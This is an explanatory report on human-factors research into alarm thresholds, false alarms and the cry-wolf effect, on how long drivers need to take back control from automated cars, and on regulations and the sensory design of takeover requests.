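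Vista-II relied on these thresholds and on preset levels of detail for each phase of flight. Horvitz and Barry later developed EVRI and EVDI, and by 1995 had built EVRI into a prototype of the next version to control which data were highlighted in colour. They preferred EVRI for live operations, because only experts made the decisions there, and saw EVDI as more useful for training. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether the engineers' decisions became faster or better.

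### The threshold for an alarm

An alarm is a simpler display decision, with only two options. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present. Let C_false be the cost of warning when there is no hazard, and C_miss the extra harm from staying silent when there is one. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Warning is therefore better when

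p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

In the engine example, halting unnecessarily loses 40 points and continuing with a fault loses 80, so the same rule gives a threshold of 40/(40 + 80), or one third. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A system with that threshold should warn even when the hazard is probably absent.

The rule applies to a single moment, but a system can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a car's sensors give a 10% chance that a vehicle ahead is stationary, and one more second of data will show whether it is. Waiting avoids a 90% chance of a false alarm but carries a 10% chance that the driver loses a second she needed. Waiting is better only if losing that second does less than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Losing a second does more harm when the driver has three seconds to react than when she has 20, so the same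 evidence can justify warning at once in the first case and waiting in the second. Takeover requests and earthquake alerts both involve this trade-off between lead time and certainty.

### Rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the intervals without one. In 100,000 intervals there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 intervals. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detector still caught 99% of hazards, about half of the alarms would be false.

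The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. In this example it is well above the 2% threshold, so warning is still right if a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, having no alarm would cause 100 × 50 = 5,000 units over the 100,000 intervals. The alarm reduces this to 1,049 units, with 999 from the false alarms and 50 from the one miss.

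Collision warnings in real driving can have a very low predictive value. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022) describes 37 people who each drove one of two car models for four weeks, for a total of more than 2,200 hours. The cars gave 2,034 forward collision warnings. Analysts reviewing the videos judged a crash to be possible and imminent in nine cases, or 0.4%. In those nine cases, the cars began to slow an average of about 1.5 seconds before the warning, so some of the drivers had probably already seen the danger.

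However, few of the other warnings were false in the sense that nothing was there, and few had no visible cause. Most of the rest concerned a real vehicle that the car was unlikely to hit. Some drivers had also chosen the most cautious setting, which gives earlier and more frequent warnings. In air traffic control, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace as false.

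### Whether people stop responding

The threshold formula assumes that people respond to every alarm. If false alarms lead them to respond slowly or not at all (the cry-wolf effect), the best threshold may be higher. Suppose the detector above also has a strict setting, which catches only 70% of hazards but gives false alarms in just 0.1% of clear intervals. The table shows the total cost over 100,000 intervals in two cases. In the first, people respond to every alarm. In the second, they respond to half of the alarms from the sensitive setting and 90% of those from the strict one, and an ignored alarm adds no cost in itself.

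| Setting | Everyone responds | Response depends on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (99% hits, 1% false alarms) | 1,049 | 3,025 |
| Strict (70% hits, 0.1% false alarms) | 1,600 | 1,940 |

The best alarm threshold depends on the strength of the cry-wolf effect, which is how much false alarms make people ignore later ones. A sensitive setting is better if people always respond to alarms; otherwise, a strict one is better.

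Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how people respond to alarms in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to act on alarms about product quality while doing other tasks. In the first experiment, 56 students received alarms that were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on their group, and could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half of the session, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

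The scoring encouraged participants to ignore alarms, so this is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. Responding was therefore worthwhile only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true, and people who ignored alarms that were usually false were maximising their scores, as Manzey and colleagues point out. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would ignore the same alarms if a miss were penalised 50 times as heavily. Another 16 of the 35 participants responded to some alarms and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them, so many people were more willing to respond than the scoring justified.

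The later experiments let people check an alarm against other data before acting. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, although the load from other tasks still affected how people responded. Similar checking may explain why Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no sign of the effect among professional controllers. They examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false, at five American control facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft on radar.

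Drivers can also check many warnings by looking, but they have less time and may not have been watching. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested 80 people in a driving simulator. Each driver got three alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle, about 18 seconds before it was due to pass. One alert was false, and no vehicle came. Drivers whose first alert was false then delayed the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the last alert, every driver had experienced one true and one false alert, and the two groups' delays of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds did not differ significantly. A false alarm may therefore do most harm when it is someone's first experience of a system, and a true alarm soon afterwards may undo much of that harm.

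Two-thirds of those alerts were true, a much higher share than for collision warnings on real roads. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites simulator studies in which people braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false.

These studies suggest that the strength of the cry-wolf effect depends more on the task than on the false alarm rate alone. It is strongest where people cannot check an alarm and lose little by ignoring it. Nobody has shown how large it is for a driver who gets one urgent warning among hundreds of others.

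### Warnings at the wrong moment

A warning can also correctly signal a hazard but come at the wrong time. Song and Wolfe showed 46 young drivers dashcam clips that each contained a hazard, and the drivers pressed a key to indicate whether it was on the left or the right. Beeps sounded half a second before the hazard appeared, a quarter of a second before, at the same moment or a tenth of a second after. Drivers responded faster with a beep at any of these times than with no beep. With the earliest beep, they responded 0.08 seconds after the hazard appeared, compared with 0.29 seconds when the beep and the hazard coincided. Their accuracy with the earliest beep was about 3% lower than with no beep, though it stayed above 90%. An evidence accumulation model predicts this combination of faster responses and slightly more errors if a warning lowers the boundary.

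Larger or less predictable errors may do more harm. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, had 36 people drive through a simulated roundabout with a collision warning whose timing varied around the intended moment. They randomly assigned people to small or large timing errors. The group with small errors trusted the warnings more, and its trust grew over the session while the other group's fell. In the within-group analysis, larger errors reduced both trust and safety when the errors were already high.

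The two studies are compatible. Song and Wolfe's beeps were never off by more than half a second and a hazard always followed, so participants had no reason to doubt them. In the roundabout, a warning that came too early, before the driver could see any danger, might look like a false alarm. Both groups were small, so the results give only a rough idea of how much error drivers will accept.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model that predicted each driver's trust with 86% accuracy from personal details and the car's movement. A car could use these predictions to adjust its warnings, but a designer would still need to test whether the adjustments improved driving, because the model predicts only trust.

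### Graded warnings

One way to address the base-rate problem is to use more than one level of warning. The detector in the earlier example gives 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are true. Suppose it could label 150 of the alarms "danger likely", 80 of which are true, and the remaining 948 "danger possible", 19 of which are true. The total numbers of true and false alarms are unchanged, but more than half of the urgent alarms are now true, so people have a reason to respond to them at once.

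The lower level is useful if the driver can respond to it with little disruption. If looking up from a tablet does a tenth as much harm as braking for no reason, and still leaves time to brake, the threshold for a "look up" signal falls from 2% to 0.2%. If there is no time to look first, the driver must either act on each level or ignore it, and the grades only give the driver more to interpret.

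Evidence that graded warnings help is limited. Colcombe's dissertation on conflict alerts compared two-stage and three-stage versions. Aids that gave more false alarms made people worse at simultaneous tracking and memory tasks, and grading the alerts by likelihood did not offset this. A report for NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, found some evidence that people respond less well to an urgent warning if an earlier, milder alert used the same sense, such as hearing.

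Graded warnings may be easier to use when people have hours or days to decide. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* proposes presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, instead of as predictions of an eruption. People then have less reason to conclude that an alert was wrong if no eruption follows.

### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations need values for the outcomes, and these are hard to obtain. For Vista-II, Barry and colleagues surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for these burns and used ratings that reflected their "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. The engineers could also change the values through menus, for example to mark a burn as critical. This worked for a small group of specialists with a shared goal. With a public alarm, most of the people burdened by false alarms are not the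 people a true alarm saves, and they may disagree about how to weigh the harm of false alarms against the benefit of true ones.

Whether to warn can depend on these values. For the detector whose alarms are 9.0% true, warning is clearly right if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold for warning is 9.1% and silence is very slightly better. A designer who cannot tell whether the ratio should be 10 or 50 cannot decide by calculation, but can see which disagreement about values affects the design.

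The probabilities may be wrong too. EVRI judges every display by the computer's model. If the model leaves out a type of fault, EVRI will assign no value to the readings that would reveal that fault, and an expert who could have recognised it may never see them. Horvitz and Barry acknowledged that their models could be incomplete, and wanted future systems to estimate how far their own diagnoses could be trusted. Engineers could open any display by hand, which gave some protection if they had time to look.

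Calculating the expected value of displayed information (EVDI) also requires a model of the user, which is difficult to build. For Vista, expert trainers modelled what trainees would believe by taking the full network of faults and removing the distinctions they thought a trainee would miss. What trainees would do was still uncertain. Horvitz and Barry tried assuming that people choose the best action given their beliefs, and alternatively that people are only more likely to choose better actions. They wanted studies of real users to test such models, and looked to psychologists for measurements of how much clutter slows people down.

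The value of a warning depends on what the driver has already noticed. A driver who is already braking for a hazard gains nothing from an alarm about it. *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (2023) describes a warning system that accounts for drivers failing to notice another vehicle, misjudging where it will go, or drawing the wrong conclusion about the situation. In simulated lane changes and junctions, it supported the driver better than a simple system that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed. But the driver was also simulated, and the researchers gave the system the driver's errors as input. A real car would have to infer from cameras and steering whether the driver had seen the other vehicle, and a wrong inference could suppress a warning the driver needed.

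## How much time a driver needs to take over

A takeover request helps only if the driver can act in the time it gives. Researchers have timed takeovers in hundreds of experimental conditions, and the average time for each condition ranges from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Some of this variation comes from differences between drivers and situations, and some from how researchers define when a takeover is complete.

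### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has about seven stages, and some are much easier to observe than others.

| Stage | What a researcher can observe |
|---|---|
| Notice the signal | The driver pauses or looks up |
| Leave the other task | The driver puts down the tablet |
| Look at the road | An eye tracker records the first glance through the windscreen |
| Understand the situation | Nothing directly, though the driver can answer questions afterwards |
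| Choose a response | Nothing until the driver acts |
| Act | Sensors record the first movement of the wheel or pedals |
| Stabilise the car | Steering and speed settle |

The stages overlap and can change order. A driver can reach for the wheel while looking up, or brake first and check the mirrors afterwards.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds two common definitions of when takeover time ends. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The review uses the second definition, partly because some experiments found that the time drivers take to get ready hardly changes between situations. This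 may be because drivers reach for the wheel largely by reflex.

Even the first control action does not show that the driver has understood the situation, because the thresholds only measure movement. A driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees by grabbing it, or brake because the alarm startled her. One driver might brake 1.5 seconds after the chime but notice a lorry close behind her only after 4 seconds. Another might spend 4 seconds checking the road and mirrors, then move smoothly into a free lane. The second driver handles the takeover better despite her longer takeover time.

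### Takeover times across studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. The 520 average takeover times in the data ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. Most respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also increase the differences between drivers. A time budget based on the average is therefore most likely to be too short for slow drivers in the conditions where everyone needs more time.

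The researchers compared conditions within each study, looked for patterns across studies, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. All three methods linked shorter takeover times to the same factors:

- a more urgent situation
- no handheld device
- no visual task, such as reading
- an earlier takeover in the same experiment
- a request that used sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual request or none

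Age had no consistent effect on takeover time across experiments. In one, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones. Another found no significant difference between age groups.

Many experiments probably underestimate how long drivers need to take over on the road, because experience makes people faster. Participants often practise first and then take over several times in an hour, while an ordinary driver may get her first urgent request months after buying the car.

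A later review of 51 studies used meta-regression, which relates differences between studies to differences in their results. It also found that a request matters a great deal, with takeover times about 65% shorter when the car gave an alert. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, were associated with times about 15% shorter. Urgent requests were associated with times 37% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues linked urgent situations to shorter times. These results may conflict partly because an urgent-sounding request differs from an urgent situation. The studies that used urgent requests may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

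The later review's result for traffic has the same problem. Takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic. But in an experiment by Körber and co-workers that varied the traffic directly, younger drivers with no other task took longer in heavy traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds). The experiment is better evidence of traffic's effect, because the studies compared in a review also differ in their simulators, instructions and hazards.

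Takeover times can be much shorter in real cars than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from tests of automated cars in California, and the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite the gap as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. However, the Californian drivers' job was to supervise the car, so their times are a poor guide to how fast someone who has been reading a book can respond.

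### Short budgets make drivers hurry

Drivers often respond faster when they have less time to take over. Liang et al. review experiments by Gold et al., Shahini et al. and Wu et al. that gave drivers different time budgets.

| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
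| Shahini | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| Shahini | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In Gold's experiment, drivers given 5 seconds to take over responded in 2.1 seconds, and drivers given 7 seconds responded in 2.9. Some of the drivers with more time may have used it to look around first. A fast response in a 5-second test therefore doesn't show that 5 seconds is enough, because drivers may respond that fast only when they have so little time. Gold and co-workers recommended at least 7 seconds, and reported that drivers' situation awareness was low even then.

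Two other experiments compared time budgets of about 4 and 7 seconds and found almost no difference in takeover time. In the later review, each extra second of budget was associated with a takeover time only 1.8% longer, a much smaller effect than in Gold's experiment.

Hurrying may make the takeover worse. The later review linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. A dangerous situation could cause both the fast response and the crash, so hurrying may not be the cause. Either way, takeover time is a poor measure of success. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to.

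### Whether a budget can be too long

Drivers and situations differ too much for one takeover time to suit them all. Since Gold's experiment in 2013, many researchers have given drivers 7 seconds to take over. One study found this too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz gave drivers 10 seconds in the Level 3 system that it has since withdrawn.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a margin, which they call the takeover buffer:

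time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues expect takeover results to follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, she may overreact or crash. Results improve as the budget grows past that time, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. If a very early request comes before the driver can see a reason for it, she may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They expect safety to remain high after the peak, with most of the decline in comfort and efficiency. They describe the curve as qualitative and propose simulator experiments to measure it.

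Good evidence supports the rising half of the curve. Their overview of fixed time budgets includes nine experiments that compared at least two lengths. In six, researchers recommended the longest budget they tested. In a seventh, they tested budgets of up to 10 seconds and recommended at least 8.

There is much less evidence that results get worse when drivers have too much time. Most of these experiments did not test time budgets long enough to find a decline. Only one, by Wan and Wu, went beyond 15 seconds. They tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In a separate study by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Some evidence for a decline comes from two-stage warnings, which use one signal for the driver to prepare and another for her to act. In one experiment, drivers were less satisfied with a 9-second gap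 between the signals than with a 7-second gap, and they paid more attention to their other task during the longer gap. The best amount of time therefore seems to depend on the driver, the type of warning and whether researchers measure safety, comfort or efficiency.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the buffer from ten experiments by subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended budget. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But if the recommended budget in most experiments was the longest one tested, this average partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. Excluding the one experiment with a 15-second recommended budget lowers the average buffer to 5.3 seconds.

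### An experiment on adaptive budgets

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology to find out how large the buffer should be. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while participants did a memory task on a screen. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a message signalled them to take over. A collision blocked the lane 7 seconds ahead, and they had to pass it on the left.

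Each participant took over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. After each takeover, participants rated their satisfaction and how worried they had been about an accident. They also used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

Nobody crashed. In heavier traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. A harder memory task made them less satisfied and more worried, but did not significantly change how much time they wanted. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. Those who took longer to respond wanted longer budgets, roughly according to this line:

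preferred budget = 6.14 s + 0.86 × takeover time

By this formula, drivers who took 2 seconds to take over wanted about 7.9 seconds in total, and those who took 6 seconds wanted about 11.3. The formula fits very closely, but the researchers fitted it to the medians of groups with similar takeover times, so it predicts individual drivers' preferences less well.

Liang and colleagues derived a rule from these preferences. If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds to it, and otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. The rule's time budgets came closer than a fixed 7-second budget to what drivers had said they wanted. The average error was 13% smaller, and a measure that gives more weight to large errors was 16% smaller.

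Adapting to the driver may explain little of the gain. Most participants wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have come closer to their preferences, but Liang and colleagues did not report that comparison. They also tested the rule on the same drivers' answers they had used to set the buffers. They acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive budget.

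The experiment also cannot show how a longer buffer affects driving, because every time budget was 7 seconds. The buffer was the time left after the driver responded, so a driver with a 5-second buffer had taken over in 2 seconds. Liang and colleagues found the best results with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, but this could be because quick drivers, or drivers in easy situations, did well. A slow driver might not do as well if the car gave her enough extra time to have the same buffer.

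The rule jumps oddly and can give a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A driver's predicted time has to exceed 4 seconds before she gets as much time as the driver at 3.0. A smooth formula, such as the line above, would avoid this.

An adaptive system also has to predict how much time the driver will need before it asks them to take over. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) makes this prediction with CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and examines how drivers' spare mental capacity and personal characteristics affect it. Liang limits adaptive time budgets to planned and less urgent takeovers, such as the end of a motorway or an approaching construction area. If another car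 suddenly cuts in, there is no time to adapt, and the automated car has to respond by itself.

### Planning for a slow driver

The buffer protects a slow driver only if the prediction is accurate for that driver. Older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 takes longer than 7.8 seconds. The table shows what would happen to a driver who takes 7.8 seconds if the car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and does not slow down by itself.

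| How the car sets the budget | Time budget | Distance to the obstacle at the request | Time left when the slow driver acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 7.0 s | 194 m | None: the car hits the obstacle 0.8 s earlier |
| Average driver's time plus 5.3 s | 9.6 s | 267 m | 1.8 s |
| Slow driver's time plus 5.3 s | 13.1 s | 364 m | 5.3 s |

In the second case, the obstacle is about 50 metres away when the driver acts. Hard braking from this speed takes about 48 metres, so the buffer meant to make the takeover comfortable instead forces an emergency stop. In the third case, she has time to check the next lane and move over.

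The drivers who produced these figures were not in an urgent situation and might have responded faster with an obstacle ahead. Even so, the example shows why underestimating the time a driver needs is worse than overestimating it. The slow driver may crash if the car gives her only 9.6 seconds. An average driver given 13.1 seconds has 3.5 seconds more than the rule intended, and there is little evidence that this would harm her.

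If the car can't detect whether a driver is slow, it could give every driver the longer time budget. This works only if the car can detect the problem from 364 metres away. A map can show the end of the motorway from much further away, but a sensor may not detect a stopped vehicle until the car is closer.

### What the law requires

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the time a driver has to take over depends on the situation. The car must normally wait 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins an automatic stop, but an unexpected obstacle may be less than 10 seconds away. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not avoid it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

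When the car knows about an event in advance, the rule leads to a much longer time budget than most experiments use, because the car must still be able to stop in time if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. If it keeps its speed until it brakes, it must therefore make the request at least 524 metres before its exit, which is about 14.5 seconds away at that speed.

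If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. When the speed limit for these systems rose to 130 km/h, amendments added rules for this manoeuvre and for automatic lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A further amendment allows regular lane changes only on roads where the car can detect how fast other vehicles are approaching and handle that speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

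In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation that covers fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to demonstrate in a safety case that their systems are safe enough. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries as Regulation No. 185, and it will count as adopted unless they object within six months.

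China has taken a similar approach with GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which the government issued on 30 July 2026. The standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's readiness from 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the system must also drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person.

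The standard defines when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that, under the February draft, a car whose driver ignored a takeover request would have to carry out a manoeuvre that could include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in June that a later draft gave already approved models until August 2028 to comply.

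*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to China's rules, cites the industry ministry's statement that the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN's parallel global regulation on automated driving. None of these accounts mentions a minimum transition period like the 10 seconds in Regulation No. 157. IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary of the text as of March, lists one appendix on monitoring the driver's ability to take over and another on Level 3 driving on expressways.

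Monitoring whether a driver is available is easier than predicting how long she will need to take over. A driver holding a tablet could pass the UN regulation's check by blinking and moving her head, and still need several seconds more than one who is watching the road. Cameras that track her gaze could help the car estimate the difference, but it is unclear how ready they are. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe signals of visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use, but they list the same signals as still emerging in their table of possible inputs.

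## Sound, vibration, light and smell as takeover signals

A driver looking at a tablet has to notice a takeover request before she can respond. Drivers tend to take over faster when the request uses sound or vibration than when it is purely visual. But a chime or buzz doesn't explain why the driver needs to take over, so designers often combine signals for several senses.

### What each sense can carry

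A driver can notice a sound wherever she is looking, and a vibrating seat too if she can feel it. Both take effect almost at once, but a simple tone or buzz conveys little more than "pay attention" unless she has learned a code. A picture can show which lane is free or where another vehicle is, but she has to look at it.

A driver who is looking away can understand a spoken message, but she has to wait for the end of the sentence. The words "take over please" lasted 1.1 seconds in an experiment reported in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of drivers who had been sleeping, used an announcement that is 15 words long in English. At 150 words a minute, that takes 6 seconds, which is acceptable for those drivers, who had 30 seconds to take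 over, but too long for a driver who has 7.

Multiple resource theory offers one way to choose which sense a takeover signal should use. According to the theory, people draw on partly separate pools of attention for seeing, hearing and touch, so a driver watching a film has more attention to spare for a vibration than for another picture or sound. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on vibration cues, Pandey (2021) points out that two tasks can interfere even when they use different senses. For example, reading a book and listening to the news both use language. A spoken takeover request may therefore interfere with reading on a tablet more than a chime would.

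### Signalling urgency

People generally hear a sound as more urgent if it is higher-pitched, louder or repeated faster. Stronger and faster vibrations have a similar effect. *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025) reviews an experiment in which a faster speaking rate also conveyed urgency, but emotional tone had little effect on how people took over.

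The repetition rate can also show that time is running out. In the study of sleeping drivers, a tone sounded every 5 seconds, became continuous after 25 seconds and changed to an alarm at 30 seconds, when the car stopped. Loudness is harder to use because the signal has to be audible over music and road noise, but a sudden loud sound can startle a driver into braking or steering before looking.

Urgent signals also tend to be annoying, and drivers may switch off alarms that annoy them. In research that Pandey reviews, warnings that used more senses seemed more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying. In another experiment, participants found seat vibration less annoying than sound. Annoyance matters most for signals that drivers get every day. Drivers have little reason to disable an unpleasant takeover request that comes once in several months.

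### The same message through two senses

Redundancy means sending the same message through more than one sense. Suppose a driver misses a chime one time in 10 and a vibration one time in five. If the misses are independent, she misses both one time in 50. But a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film may well miss both, so the real gain is smaller.

Redundant signals can also save time, because the driver can react to whichever she notices first. If each signal independently takes either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds to notice, with equal probability, she notices a single signal after 1 second on average and the first of two after 0.75 seconds.

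Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of three signals: a red pop-up on the dashboard screen, a voice telling the driver to take over immediately, and a vibrating seat back. The 30 drivers watched a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove at 50 km/h. Each driver got each combination once, 7 seconds before a collision. A takeover failed if the driver did not complete it in time or hit the obstacle. The table covers the 114 takeovers with usable data.

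| Signal | Failed takeovers | Mean time to look up and start acting | Mean time to grip the wheel and brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, speech and vibration | 1 of 29 | 0.99 s | 2.07 s |
| Picture and speech | 2 of 28 | 1.43 s | 2.12 s |
| Speech and vibration | 2 of 29 | 1.54 s | 2.01 s |
| Picture and vibration | 8 of 28 | 2.82 s | 3.51 s |

The combination without speech performed much worse than the other three. Its two stages together took 6.3 seconds on average, almost the whole time budget. Of its 28 takeovers, 10 came within a second of a collision, compared with 11 of 86 for the other three combinations together. Adding a third signal to a pair that already included speech shortened the first stage but not the second.

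Wang and colleagues conclude that sound is essential, but their experiment cannot show whether a plain chime would have worked as well as the voice. Removing the sound also removed the only instruction available to a driver looking at her phone. The vibration came from a massage cushion, and the drivers did not know what form the takeover request would take, so some may have felt the cushion start and had to look around for the reason.

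The evidence on braking is weaker. The researchers report that vibration made drivers brake harder, perhaps because it startled them. Yet drivers braked most gently after the triple signal, which included vibration. The published test statistic for braking, an F value of 0.66, also shows no sign that the signals differed.

Pictures and vibration did much better in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026), an experiment that used no sound in its requests. Its 40 participants trained on the signals for 10 minutes, then each did 18 takeovers at 60 mph. They first touched the wheel or brake after 1.38 seconds with both signals together, 1.61 seconds with the picture alone and 1.65 seconds with vibration alone. They began to steer around the obstacle after 2.13 seconds with both signals, 2.50 with the picture and 2.55 with vibration. At 60 mph, a car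 travels about 10 metres in the almost 0.4 seconds that using both signals saved.

The faster reactions did not always lead to better takeovers. With the combined signal, a simple alert produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres, with peak accelerations averaging 9.1 metres per second squared. The average fell to 7.6 when the signal also showed where nearby traffic was. Vibration was a poor way to give instructions. When only a moving vibration pattern on the seat indicated which way to steer, drivers took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, longer than with any other signal.

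Drivers can react more slowly to a warning that uses two senses than to one that uses a single sense. In a study of lane-departure warnings that Pandey describes, drivers reacted sooner to seat vibration alone than to vibration with a rumble-strip sound, although they trusted the combination more. A second signal gives the driver another chance to notice the warning but also adds something to interpret, particularly if the two signals differ in timing, direction or meaning.

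### Vibration that describes the road

The signals described so far are all meant to make the driver act. Pandey wanted to inform drivers about the road ahead without interrupting what they were doing. He attached two small vibrating devices to people's upper arms and used five vibration patterns to mean accident, traffic jam, roadworks, animal on the road or road closed. The 134 people in the main analysis played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car, which does not rely on its driver to take over, drove for 16 minutes. Half of them got a vibration 25 seconds before each event.

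People with the vibrations correctly identified an average of 4.3 of the five events, compared with 3.3 for people without them. For the group with vibrations, the road view went blank 20 seconds before each event, so they had to answer mainly from the pattern on their arm. They looked up at the road an average of 36 times, compared with 134 for the other group. Game scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and people did not find the vibrations disruptive. The results show that people can learn a small set of vibration patterns in about 10 minutes, but not whether such cues make a takeover faster or safer, because nobody had to take over.

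Looking up less often would be dangerous at Level 2. Even at Level 3, a driver who relies on the cues may know less about hazards that don't have their own cue pattern.

The patterns also have to be easy to tell apart. The patterns for roadworks and for an animal used the same vibration, with the same strength and pulse length, and differed mainly in how the pulses moved between the two devices. Experienced testers could easily tell them apart, but some participants could not. The roadworks pattern also helped people less than the other four.

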